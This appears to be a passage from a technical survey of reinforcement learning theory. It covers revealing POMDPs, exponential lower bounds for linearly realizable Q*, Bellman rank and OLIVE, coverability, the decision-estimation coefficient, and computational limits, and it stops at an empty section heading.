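For the light, γ equals α. In general, γ lies between α/√S and 4α times the square root of the number of possible observations. Moitra's tutorial *Algorithmic Aspects of Reinforcement Learning I* explains that, under observability, if two observers start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then see the same actions and observations, their beliefs on average grow closer. The learner can therefore ignore all but its recent history with little loss. This holds even if the environment's early states have a lasting effect on its later ones.

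Liu and colleagues prove that a simple optimistic algorithm learns every weakly revealing environment with a number of episodes that is polynomial in the numbers of hidden states, actions and observations, in H, in 1/α and in 1/ε. The algorithm keeps every model that satisfies the condition and explains the data nearly as well as the best one, and it plans each episode with the most optimistic of them. If the model is wrong about the hidden states, its predictions about the observations must be wrong too, by an amount that depends on α, so the data eventually rule it out. (Finding the best model and policy can take an enormous amount of computation, which is a separate difficulty.)

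Some dependence on α is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues show that in some environments every algorithm needs on the order of 1/(αH) episodes, or A^(H−1) if that is smaller. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves further lower bounds for this class.

When there are more hidden states than possible observations, as in the red and blue example, a single observation can never satisfy the condition, but a sequence of several may. If the condition holds for sequences of m observations, a variant of the algorithm works. It follows its chosen policy for part of the episode, then acts at random to see what the hidden state leads to. It needs a number of episodes polynomial in A^m, and no algorithm can avoid a factor of A^(m−1) in the worst case. The original lock reveals its state only when the m observations span the whole episode, so this bound is again exponential in H.

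Noisy sensors probably satisfy the condition in many robots, at least for the quantities they measure. It is less clear whether games with hidden information do. An opponent's bets in poker reveal something about the cards, but two hands that the opponent always plays the same way look identical until the cards are shown. Patients may differ in a lasting way that no test shows, so each episode takes place in one of several environments and the learner is never told which. Liu and colleagues note that this problem is also exponentially hard in the worst case, but tractable under further assumptions, such as learning the patient's type at the end of each episode.

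Yet programs have learned to play poker and StarCraft well, where players see only part of the game. The condition is sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary, and it can fail even when the hidden information barely matters. If a hidden switch affects only the final reward, by 0.01, then α is zero, but a learner that ignores the switch loses at most 0.01 per episode.

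## Why a simple value function is not enough

In a linear MDP, every policy's Q-function is linear in the features because the transitions are. Theorists long hoped that a much weaker assumption would be enough, namely that Q* alone is linear:

Q*(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ,

where the learner knows the d features φ and has to find the d weights θ for each step. This is a case of realizability, the assumption that the learner's hypothesis class contains the true Q*. In linear regression, about d good measurements determine d weights, however many inputs are possible. A learner that knew θ could play optimally, so the number of trials might be expected to grow only polynomially with d and H. Between 2019 and 2021, a series of papers proved that it can grow exponentially.

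### Errors that multiply

The regression argument works when episodes last one step. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) describes a method that picks a few informative state-action pairs, tries each many times and fits the weights by least squares. With 20 features, about 100 pairs are enough, even if there are billions of states and actions.

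In longer episodes, the learner cannot measure Q* directly at the early steps, because the reward it collects depends on how well it plays later. It can instead work backwards from estimated targets, as LSVI-UCB does. In a linear MDP, the expected targets are linear in the features even if the estimates are wrong. If only Q* is linear, this is guaranteed only when the estimates are exactly right. Fitting a linear function to slightly non-linear targets can magnify the error by a factor of about √(2d), where d is the number of features, and the magnified error then distorts the targets one step earlier. With 20 features and ten steps, the bound on the error grows by a factor of 1.6 billion.

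A cleverer algorithm might avoid this, but the lower bounds show that no algorithm can in general.

### A billion nearly perpendicular directions

The main lower bounds rely on the fact that the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension d, even though at most d can be exactly perpendicular.

We can check this for 3,000 dimensions. Make each vector by setting every coordinate to +1/√3000 or −1/√3000 by coin toss, so that its length is 1. The inner product of two such vectors is then the average of 3,000 random signs, which has a standard deviation of 0.018. An inner product beyond ±1/6 would be nine standard deviations from zero, and its probability is below 1.7 × 10^−18. A billion vectors form 5 × 10^17 pairs, so the expected number of pairs beyond ±1/6 is less than one. Some set of a billion vectors therefore has no such pair.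 (The papers use a more cautious formula, exp(γ²d/8) vectors with inner products of at most γ, which requires 6,000 dimensions for a billion.)

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, apply this to the tree lock. Suppose the lock has 30 binary choices, and each position in the tree has its own vector of 3,000 features. Q* is 1 for moves along the winning path and 0 for all others. If the weights at each step equal the vector of the right position, the linear prediction is 1 for the right move and between −1/6 and 1/6 for every other move. These predictions are accurate enough to choose every action correctly. But the learner does not know the weights, and a failed code earns zero, so finding the right code still takes hundreds of millions of trials.

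Their theorem covers deterministic environments with two actions and known transitions, and it holds even if the Q-functions of all policies are linear up to an error of order √(H/d). A simple optimal policy helps even less. A single feature, +1 for one button and −1 for the other, can express the lock's optimal policy exactly with one weight per step, but the learner still has to find the code to set those weights.

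This example depends on the small approximation error. If Q* were exactly linear, a failed code would earn a small reward, such as 0.013, equal to the inner product of its vector with the weights. Each failure would therefore give one linear equation, and about 3,000 failures would be enough to solve for the weights. Wen and Van Roy proved in 2013 that exact linearity is enough for efficient learning when transitions and rewards are deterministic, because every episode either matches the learner's prediction or removes one dimension of uncertainty about the weights.

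### Hiding the equations in noise

Weisz and colleagues make Q* exactly linear but hide these equations in random rewards. Their learner chooses among, say, a billion actions, each with its own feature vector. One secret action is always the best. Taking it gives a reward and ends the game. Before the last level, any other action gives no reward and leads one level deeper into a tree, where the secret action gives a smaller reward. At the last level, a wrong action gives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability, chosen so that the average reward is exactly linear in the features.

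Suppose the episode has 30 steps and the inner products are at most 1/6. On the first move, the secret action is worth at least 0.27 more than any other. But at the last level, a wrong action yields a reward less than once in two trillion tries. A learner with a simulator can go straight to that level, but it would need trillions of queries to see one reward, so it does better to try the actions one after another.

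In general, the number of queries is exponential in d or in H, whichever gives fewer queries. This construction has deterministic transitions, so determinism alone does not make the problem easy.

The construction depends on tiny differences between actions at the last level. If the best action's value instead exceeded every other action's by at least a constant Δ, a learner with a simulator could succeed. It would first estimate the weights for the last step until every prediction was within Δ/2 of the truth, which would identify the best action in every state at that step. Playing those actions would let it measure Q* at the previous step without bias, so the errors would no longer multiply. Du and colleagues prove that this takes a polynomial number of samples.

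### A constant gap without a simulator

Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove that a constant gap is not enough for a learner that has to reach states by acting. Their environment also has a secret action, and each state is named after the action that led to it. When the learner takes action b in state a, it can compute

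p = 1/3 + v(a) · v(b)

from the two vectors. This number lies between 1/6 and 1/2.

- If b is wrong, the learner pays a fee of p/3. The game continues in state b with probability p and otherwise ends.
- If b is the secret action, the learner earns p and the game ends.

The best move in state b is the secret action, which pays 1/3 + v(b) · v(secret). A wrong action b in state a is therefore worth

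−p/3 + p × (1/3 + v(b) · v(secret)) = p v(b) · v(secret).

The fee cancels the constant, so Q* is exactly linear, with features p v(b) and weights v(secret). The secret action is worth p, which is at least 1/6, and a wrong one is worth at most 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The gap is therefore at least 1/12. (The full construction also covers repeated actions, which reduces the gap to 1/24.)

The learner can compute the fee and the probability of continuing in advance, so before the last step a wrong guess only rules out one action. At the last step, a wrong action b earns a reward of p v(b) · v(secret), and about 3,000 such rewards would be enough to work out the secret. A simulator could supply them immediately. A learner without one continues past each step with probability at most 1/2, so it reaches the last step of a 40-step episode at most once in 500 billion attempts on average. It also tries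 fewer than two actions per episode on average, so trying half of a billion actions takes at least 250 million episodes.

Having many actions does not by itself make a problem hard, since the one-step problem is easy with any number of them. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that a problem can also be hard without a billion actions. In its construction, the secret is a string of n yes-or-no choices, which the learner guesses over many steps instead of with a single action. The optimal values are fourth-degree polynomials in the secret, so a linear function of about n⁴ features can express them. Hiding 30 choices takes about 30 actions, 900 steps and 810,000 features, ignoring constants.

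For deterministic transitions, the same paper gives an algorithm whose complexity is polynomial in (dH/ε)^A, so it is practical at best when there are very few actions. The paper leaves open whether fixing the number of actions is enough for an efficient algorithm when transitions are random.

### What makes linear values learnable

The next table summarises the results for exactly linear Q*. The exponential entries are for problems where the number of actions may grow with d and H.

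| Further assumption | With a simulator | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exponential | Exponential |
| Deterministic transitions | Exponential | Exponential |
| Constant gap | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Constant gap, deterministic transitions, fixed starting state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Deterministic transitions and rewards, fixed starting state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear Bellman completeness | Polynomial | Polynomial |

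Linear Bellman completeness deals with the multiplying errors directly. It requires that for any weights θ, right or wrong, there are weights θ′ such that

φ(s, a) · θ′ = immediate reward + average of max over a′ of φ(s′, a′) · θ

for every state s and action a. In other words, one step of lookahead turns any linear function into another linear function. The regression targets are then linear on average even while the learner's estimates are poor. Linear MDPs have this property.

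Chaudhry and Ren emphasise that completeness also lets the learner reuse data. For any candidate weights, the average one-step prediction error under a given policy is the policy's average features multiplied by a difference between two weight vectors. The learner can therefore test every candidate on data from a single policy, as in supervised learning, provided the data cover enough directions in feature space.

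Adding a feature can break completeness. Suppose a game satisfies completeness, and its designer adds the background colour of the screen as a feature. Q* is still linear, because the new feature can have a weight of zero. But completeness now also requires the current features to predict the average colour of the next screen linearly. If that colour depends on details the features leave out, completeness fails. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, consider this a serious drawback for neural networks with billions of parameters, where nobody can select the features one by one.

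An alternative is to assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear, which remains true when features are added. Learning then takes only a polynomial number of samples. For deterministic transitions with random starting states and rewards, Ke and colleagues give an algorithm that is also fast to run. Its regret over K episodes is of order √(d²H⁶K). Once the algorithm has enough data about every action in a state, it stops changing its choice there. The total rewards it has recorded from such states therefore remain valid measurements of its current policy, and it does not have to collect them again.

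Many standard tests, including simulated robots and Atari games without added randomness, have deterministic transitions and a random start. This does not imply that every policy's Q-function in these tests is linear in a manageable number of known features.

### Environments that look alike

Engineers also hope to train an agent on several similar environments and use it in others. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, ask how similar the environments have to be.

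Their condition of weak proximity requires the environments to have the same states and actions, similar rewards and similar transition probabilities. A single policy must also be nearly optimal in all of them from the starting state. If an episode has 100 steps and the rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, with identical transitions, no policy's value differs by more than 0.01 between environments. An agent can then train in just one of them. But differences of 0.01 per step can add up to 1, which is the maximum total reward for an episode in their setting.

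Differences of that size, of order 1/H, can make generalization exponentially hard. In the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of A^H or 2^d queries, whichever is smaller, to find a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. This holds even if the learner has a simulator, all the environments share the same deterministic transitions, and a simple tree search can solve each environment separately.

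Suppose, for example, that an agent faces two environments, and going left at the start gives a reward of 1 in both. Going right leads to a fork, where only the upper branch gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and only the lower branch does in the second. Going right and then taking the correct branch is also optimal in each environment, but a fixed policy that goes right gets only 1/2 on average. An agent that solves the environments one at a time has no reason to prefer left. The proof hides a shared policy of this kind among the A^H paths of a tree.

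Strong proximity rules out the fork because it requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, an agent can choose its actions one step at a time. At each step, it tries every action in a random sample of environments, adds the reward to an estimate of the best value obtainable afterwards, and picks the action with the highest average. For two actions, 100 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 1.8 billion trials, plus the work of estimating the later values, compared with about 10^30 paths in the tree.

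The guarantee holds however much the rewards differ, so agreement about good actions matters more than similar rewards. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that requiring identical deterministic transitions is very restrictive in practice.

### Are these examples contrived?

The objection to worst-case bounds over all transition tables applies here too. In these constructions, the features of different actions are nearly perpendicular, so trying one action gives almost no information about another, much as the entries of an arbitrary table are independent. Exact linearity excludes most tables, but some of the remaining ones still contain a combination lock.

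Du and colleagues argue that their example is not pathological, because almost any random choice of feature vectors produces a hard environment. This defence is weak because features are useful when they give similar vectors to situations that call for similar behaviour, and random vectors do not. The number of dimensions is less of a problem for their argument, since large neural networks can have thousands of features in their last layer.

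Chaudhry and Ren report an experiment that provides better evidence. They estimated the value of one fixed policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, from data collected in advance. They used features from a neural network trained to evaluate that policy, so the policy's Q-function should have been approximately linear in them. The learner repeatedly fitted its predictions to the reward plus its own predicted value for the next state. With a million samples from the policy itself, the estimates were fairly accurate. When they added data from random behaviour, the estimates became much worse, even though the original samples were still included. In ordinary regression with a correct linear model, extra data of this kind should not make the estimates worse.

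This suggests that errors can multiply with realistic features too, not only in constructions with a secret action. But the features were only approximately right, so the experiment does not test the lower bounds for exactly linear values. The learner also had a fixed data set, whereas an online learner can collect new data with its current policy and discover some of its errors.

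## General conditions for learning from few samples

Most of the positive results so far have their own assumption, algorithm and proof. In supervised learning, a single condition, finite VC dimension, determines whether a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable from a limited number of examples. When it holds, picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the examples is close to the best possible method. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, calls this theory "more or less complete" and asks whether reinforcement learning can have a similar one. Theorists have proposed several candidate conditions since 2016. Many of them limit how often a learner can make a large prediction error after dropping every hypothesis that failed an earlier test.

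### A table of prediction errors

Suppose the learner has a list of N candidates for Q*, and one of them is correct. Each candidate f has its own policy, which always takes the action with the highest f-value. A correct candidate is consistent from one step to the next, because its value now equals the reward plus its value at the next step, on average. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, measure departures from this rule with the average Bellman error:

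E(f, π, h) = average of [ f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_(h+1), a_(h+1)) ].

Here x is the learner's observation, a its action and r its reward. The learner follows policy π until step h, then takes the actions with the highest f-values at steps h and h + 1.

For each step h, these errors form a table with a row for each candidate's policy and a column for each candidate. The column for Q* contains only zeros. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of these H tables. A table has rank at most M if we can give each row and each column a list of M numbers so that every entry is the inner product of its row's list and its column's list.

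For example, a camera may show any of a million images while only five hidden states determine the images, rewards and transitions. Let p₁, …, p₅ be the probabilities that policy π is in each hidden state at step h, and let e₁, …, e₅ be the average error of candidate f in each of them. The candidate picks its action from the image, the image depends only on the hidden state, and what follows depends only on the hidden state and the action. The errors e₁, …, e₅ are therefore the same however the learner got there, and

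E(f, π, h) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + p₄e₄ + p₅e₅.

If a candidate is too high by 0.5 in the third state and correct elsewhere, a policy that reaches the third state with probability 0.2 gives an error of 0.1. With a million candidates, the table of these errors has a trillion entries, but every row is a combination of the same five rows, so the Bellman rank is at most five.

The two 30-choice locks have very different ranks. In the tree lock, a wrong candidate places the reward at one position and makes an error at the last step only if the learner goes there. Almost every policy therefore reveals errors in different candidates, and the rank is about half a billion. In the chain lock, the learner at any step is either in the one state from which it can still reach the reward or has already lost the chance to reach it, so the rank is at most two.

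### At most five surprises per step

Jiang and colleagues use this property in an algorithm called OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination):

1. Pick the remaining candidate that predicts the highest total reward from the start.
2. Follow its policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its error at every step. If the errors add up to almost nothing, return this policy.
3. Otherwise, choose a step where the error is large. Follow the same policy for another batch, but take a random action at that step.
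4. Use this batch to estimate the error of every remaining candidate at that step, discard those with a large error, and start again.

The random action lets the learner test all the candidates on the same data, using for each candidate the episodes where the random action matches the candidate's choice. Only one step is random, so this multiplies the number of episodes needed by A instead of A^H.

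The policy that OLIVE returns is nearly optimal. OLIVE never discards Q*, so the most optimistic candidate predicts a total reward at least as high as the optimal value. For any candidate, the predicted total reward minus what its policy actually earns equals the sum of its errors over the H steps. If the most optimistic candidate's errors sum to almost zero, its policy therefore earns close to the optimal value.

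The rank limits the number of rounds. Ignoring sampling error, suppose OLIVE has just finished a round at step h in the camera example. Every remaining candidate satisfies p₁e₁ + … + p₅e₅ = 0, where p₁, …, p₅ are the probabilities for the policy OLIVE followed in that round. OLIVE returns to step h only if a remaining candidate has a nonzero error there under its own policy. This cannot happen if that policy's five probabilities are a linear combination of the lists from earlier rounds at step h. Each round at step h therefore needs a list of five probabilities that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and there can be at most five such lists. OLIVE therefore stops after at most 5H rounds, regardless of the number of images.

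With sampling error included, the number of episodes is of order

M²H³A log(N/δ) / ε²,

up to smaller logarithmic factors, if an episode's total reward is at most 1. For five hidden states, ten steps, four actions, a million candidates, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, this is about 170 million episodes, ignoring constants. A tabular learner that treats each image as a state needs about 4 billion on the same scale. With a billion images it needs 4 trillion, while OLIVE's number stays the same.

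### Three extensions

Some environments, such as factored ones, are easy to learn even though their Bellman rank can be large. Sun, Jiang and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, prove that a broad class of methods that don't model the environment, including OLIVE, can need exponentially many episodes in factored environments. They propose an alternative measure, the witness rank, for learners that start with a list of candidate models and test their predictions about the next state. The witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank, and it is small in factored environments.

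*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) keeps the value functions but replaces the rank with a count like the eluder dimension. This count, the Bellman-eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy gives some candidate value function a large average error, while that candidate's errors under all earlier policies are small. It is small whenever the Bellman rank is small, up to a logarithmic factor. Under the completeness condition from the previous section, it is also small whenever the class of value functions has a small eluder dimension.

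Their algorithm, GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), keeps all its past data. Before each episode, it finds the candidates whose squared one-step errors on that data are nearly as small as possible, and follows the most optimistic of them. Its regret is of order H√(dK log N), where d is the Bellman-eluder dimension. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to d, compared with M² for OLIVE. However, GOLF requires completeness, whereas OLIVE only requires the list to contain Q*.

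*Bilinear Classes* (2021) keeps a linear structure but allows measures of error other than the Bellman error, so it covers environments where both Q* and V* are linear in known features. The additional assumption that V* is linear makes learning from few samples possible, whereas the hard examples in the previous section had only a linear Q*.

| Condition | What the learner has a list of | Main addition to Bellman rank |
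|---|---|---|
| Witness rank | Models of the environment | Factored environments |
| Bellman-eluder dimension | Value functions | Value functions with low eluder dimension |
| Bilinear classes | Value functions or models | Linear Q* and V*; in an extended version, low witness rank |

Neither the Bellman-eluder condition nor bilinear classes contains the other. Jin and colleagues point out that their Bellman-eluder condition leaves out learners that start with models, while bilinear classes leave out some problems with low eluder dimension. Steier's strict hierarchy of measures of structure, with the Bellman-eluder dimension as the broadest, is therefore too simple.

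### Where policies can go

The Bellman rank depends on the errors of the candidates. Coverability depends only on which situations the policies can reach. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed data set that somebody else collected and the data have to include whatever a good policy might encounter. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the coverability C as the smallest number for which some fixed distribution μ at each step satisfies

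probability that π visits (x, a) ≤ C × μ(x, a)

for every policy π, observation x and action a. A small C means that a single data set could cover the visits of every policy reasonably well.

They prove that C also equals a sum that is easier to compute. For each state-action pair at a given step, we take the highest probability with which any policy reaches it, then add up these probabilities. C is the largest such sum over all steps. For the first robot, the largest sum is at step 3. One policy is certain to be in the dock then, another is certain to be in the corridor, and the highest probability any policy has of being in the depot is 0.8. With two actions in each place, C = 2 × (1 + 1 + 0.8) = 5.6.

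Irrelevant details do not raise this number. Twenty random sensors split each place into about a million versions, but each version is about a million times less likely, so the sum is still 5.6. The film playing behind the robot, which increased the number of hidden states in a block MDP, does not raise it either.

Xie and colleagues show that GOLF's regret is of order H√(CK log N), up to logarithmic factors, if the list of value functions is complete. GOLF does not need to know the distribution μ. In any episode, a policy's probability of visiting a combination of state and action is at most C times that combination's probability under μ. Once the expected number of past visits to a combination reaches this bound, the squared errors in the learner's data limit how wrong its predictions there can be. The expected visits before that point total at most 2C across all combinations at a step.

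Requiring coverage of only the optimal policy would not be enough, because every environment, including the tree lock, meets this condition. The optimal policy's own visits form a distribution that covers it perfectly.

Low coverability does not imply low Bellman rank. Xie and colleagues describe an environment with three states that matter, two actions and a background that can take d forms. Its coverability is at most 6. Each wrong candidate value function predicts reward from a different background pattern. When the learner follows one candidate's policy, every other wrong candidate's overestimates and underestimates average to zero. OLIVE can therefore discard wrong candidates only one at a time, and needs on the order of a million episodes to discard a million of them. GOLF uses squared errors, which cannot cancel, so its regret grows with d only as √(log d). Like the Bellman rank, the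 Bellman-eluder dimension is about d here because it also uses average errors.

The opposite case is a one-step problem with a million actions. There are no earlier steps in which policies could differ, so all the rows of the error table are the same and the Bellman rank is 1. But the coverability is a million, because any fixed distribution gives some action a probability of at most one in a million. The low Bellman rank alone does not make this problem easy, since OLIVE's bound also contains the number of actions. The problem is easy if the rewards are a linear function of 20 known features, because the Bellman-eluder dimension is then about 20 and GOLF's guarantee does not depend on the number of actions. Coverability does not account for this linear structure.

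Xie and colleagues combine coverability and the Bellman-eluder dimension in a further measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which is small if either of them is small. GOLF's guarantee under this measure still requires completeness. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build a complete list of value functions for environments with an irrelevant background, and they call their result for these environments a "luckiness" guarantee because it applies if the list happens to be complete.

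### Regret against information

All these conditions are sufficient for fast learning, but an environment that fails them may still be easy. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced a measure that also gives a lower bound for every algorithm. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is the value of a game. The learner has a class of environments that contains the true one, and a current guess Ê. It chooses a probability distribution p over policies, trying to make the following quantity small. An opponent then chooses an environment E from the class to make it large:

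average over π drawn from p of [ V_E(π_E) − V_E(π) − γ D²(E(π), Ê(π)) ].

- V_E(π_E) − V_E(π) is the regret for one episode, the difference in environment E between the best policy π_E and the policy π that the learner follows.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance between what the learner would observe in E and what the guess Ê predicts. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no outcome in common. A large distance means that the episode is likely to reveal that the guess is wrong.
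- γ is the exchange rate, or how much regret the learner will accept for one unit of information.

The DEC is the value of this game for the least favourable guess. If the DEC is small, the learner can choose its policies so that in each episode it either loses little or learns a lot.

Suppose the guess is an average of all 2^30 tree locks, so that every code is equally likely to work. There is always some code that the learner tries with probability at most 2^−30. If the opponent makes that code the correct one, the learner loses almost 1 and gains only about 3 × 2^−30 units of information, so the value of the game stays above ½ until γ reaches about 180 million. If the guess is a similar average of chain locks, every failure shows where the first mistake was. This gives the learner at least 0.59 units of information, so the value is below zero once γ exceeds 1.7.

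This game leads directly to an algorithm, called Estimation-to-Decisions. Before each episode, it estimates the environment from its data, uses the estimate as the guess and draws a policy from the p that solves the game. Its regret over K episodes is at most of order

K × DEC + γ × (cost of estimation),

for the best choice of γ. With N candidate environments, the cost of estimation is at most about log N. The lower bound for every algorithm is similar but lacks the cost of estimation, so its second term is just γ. For A slot machines, the DEC is about A/γ. The lower bound is then about √(AK), and the upper bound is √(AK log N). With a million candidates, they differ by a factor of about 3.7.

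Foster and colleagues use the DEC to recover many known lower bounds, including the exponential one for a linear Q*. But for slot machines whose rewards are linear in d features, the DEC gives a lower bound of √(dK), while the true regret is of order d√K. With 400 features, the lower bound is too small by a factor of 20.

### How tight the coefficient is now

The 2021 lower bound had two other weaknesses. It considered only environments close to the guess, and it required the guess to belong to the class. The tree lock shows why the second restriction matters. If the guess must be a lock with a particular code, the learner can try that code, and either the lock opens or the guess turns out to be wrong by the maximum distance of 2. The restriction therefore makes the problem look easy, although finding the code takes about half a billion trials on average.

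Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed both weaknesses. In their version, the opponent can choose only environments whose average squared distance from the guess is at most ε², instead of being penalized for distance. The guess can be a mixture of environments. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible average loss per episode lies between the values of this game at ε = √(1/K) and ε = √(log N/K). They also proved a version for learners that only have to return a good policy at the end. These learners can explore with one distribution of policies and choose their final policy from another.

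A gap due to estimation remains between the bounds. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) calls this gap one of the main open questions about the DEC and suggests a reason for it. The DEC's lower bound generalises a classical method that compares two hypotheses at a time, whereas the usual proofs for linear rewards compare many at once.

The gap between the DEC's upper and lower bounds is modest for a short list of environments, but for a rich class the upper bound can be useless. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) discusses slot-machine problems with so many possible kinds of noise that estimating the full distribution of rewards is hopeless. The upper bound then gives no guarantee, even though the learner only needs to know which average is highest. A coarser estimate is easier to learn but may lose information the learner needs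 for its decisions, and *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) proposes a way to balance the two. For now, the DEC determines the best possible regret up to the estimation error, which may or may not be small.

### Learning with only a list of policies

An engineer may have a class of policies, such as all those a particular neural network can express, but no suitable list of value functions or environments. The learner then tries to do nearly as well as the best policy in the class, which may not be optimal. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known worst-case result that some classes require on the order of N/ε² episodes, where N is the smallest of A^H, SA and the number of policies.

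Many policy classes are far easier to learn. Suppose a robot can carry on or raise an alarm at each of 30 steps, and there are a billion possible states at each step. Each policy in the class raises the alarm in exactly one state at one step and carries on otherwise. The class has 30 billion policies, but no episode contains more than one alarm. The learner can collect data with 30 policies, each of which raises the alarm at one particular step whatever the state, and use the data to evaluate the whole class. It needs on the order of H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

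Jia and colleagues express this property as the spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. It is 31 for the alarm policies, compared with 2^30 if all policies are allowed. When the learner has a simulator, a small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for learning from few samples in every environment, up to factors of H and the logarithm of the number of policies. The spanning capacity is the closest counterpart to the VC dimension so far, since it depends only on the policy class.

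Without a simulator, small spanning capacity is no longer sufficient. Jia and colleagues construct a policy class that has it but takes more than any polynomial number of episodes to learn. They show that learning is efficient if the class also has the sunflower property. Roughly, this requires a small core set of policies whose episodes can be used in place of those from all the other policies, except for episodes that pass through a few special states. The 30 alarm policies form such a core set.

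The spanning capacity assumes the least favourable environment, but Li proves that low coverability does not, in general, let a learner do better. In one setting with constant coverability, every algorithm that has only a class of policies needs a number of samples exponential in H, even with a simulator. Yet low coverability is enough for GOLF, which has a complete list of value functions, so the difference must come from what the learner knows about values. Li regards the result as a formal version of the common belief that policy-learning methods cannot explore.

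### What the general theory leaves open

Analysis under these conditions is still worst-case, but over a smaller class of environments, as with the production line. OLIVE's bound holds even for the hardest environment with a given Bellman rank, and the opponent in the DEC game picks the hardest environment in the class.

The measures are also hard to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate the effective horizon of a game from its complete table. The Bellman rank depends on both the game and the learner's list of value functions, so a game has no Bellman rank of its own. For a deep network, the list contains every function the network can express. Steier notes that researchers can rarely check completeness in practice.

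Neural networks cause a more serious problem. Foster and colleagues show that learning can take on the order of 2^d rounds, or about a billion for d = 30, even if each round has only one step and the reward is the output of a single artificial neuron with d inputs. This neuron, a ReLU, outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. When the threshold is high and the weights are unknown, nearly every action earns nothing, so the learner must again search for a rare rewarding action, as with a combination lock. The eluder dimension of this class must also be exponential in d, since a small one would guarantee fast learning.

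Defenders can reply that this is a fact about the problem, not a defect of the measure, because no algorithm does better on the whole class. But it means that "the value function is a small neural network" is too weak an assumption for a useful guarantee, which would need a narrower description of the networks that occur in practice. These measures do not provide one.

They can also point out that VC theory is itself a worst-case theory. Li concedes that its results "can be rather pessimistic", and researchers later developed measures that take the actual distribution of examples into account. Bellman rank and coverability already do something similar, since they depend on the environment as well as the class. A learner doesn't have to know them in advance. GOLF never uses the value of C, and OLIVE can start with a low guess for M and double it whenever it proves too small. Jiang and colleagues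 also consider the examples behind the exponential lower bounds "fairly pathological".

This is a good defence of the measures as explanations. They identify what the known easy cases have in common, and a theorist could have used them to predict that the difficulty of a problem with five hidden states and a million images depends on the states rather than the images. Their predictions about particular environments remain largely untested, but researchers could test one without computing coverability, by adding an irrelevant film to the background of a game. The coverability would stay the same, so a learner like GOLF with a complete list of value functions should need few additional episodes. If a deep learning algorithm slowed down sharply, its network or its way of exploring would have to be the cause.

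## When the data suffice but the computation does not

The guarantees in the previous section limit the number of episodes a learner needs, but not the computation it does between them. Suppose a value function has 20 weights, each with 100 possible settings, for a total of 10^40 candidates. The number of episodes that OLIVE and GOLF need grows with the natural logarithm of this total, which is only about 92. But before each batch of episodes, they have to find the most optimistic candidate that still fits the data. A computer that checked a billion candidates per second would take about 3 × 10^23 years to check them all.

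A learner can sometimes compensate for slow computation by using more rounds. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, mention an old trick for making a slow learner look fast. If its computation takes 2^100 operations, it can act arbitrarily for the first 2^100 rounds and only then use the result. Its computing time is then modest compared with the number of rounds, K, and its regret still eventually grows more slowly than K, but the benefit comes too late to be useful. Kosoy and Pathak therefore call a learner efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times K raised to a power below 1.

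### Searching the surviving candidates

Least squares finds the best of infinitely many linear functions by solving a system of equations, without checking them one by one. LSVI-UCB relies on this in linear MDPs. It adds a bonus to each estimate, but least squares still works because one step of lookahead in a linear MDP turns any function into a linear one.

Under linear Bellman completeness, only linear functions are sure to stay linear after a Bellman backup. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, explain that this rules out the usual bonuses, which are not linear in the features. The known alternative is to keep every set of weights that fits the data and choose the most optimistic. But whether the weights for one step fit depends on the highest value that they and the next step's weights give to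 any action, so the remaining weights can form an irregular region. A program that keeps improving its current choice may then get stuck far from the best one. This method needs only a polynomial number of episodes, but nobody knows how to do the search quickly.

Theorists often set the computational difficulty aside by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves some stated optimization problem and whose running time is not counted. They call an algorithm oracle-efficient if everything else it does takes polynomial time. How much this label means depends on the oracle. OLIVE, for example, would be efficient by definition if the oracle returned the most optimistic surviving candidate. Steier points out that the oracle for linear models can be ordinary regression, which takes little compute, while for neural networks it is gradient descent, which often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

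### A logic puzzle as an environment

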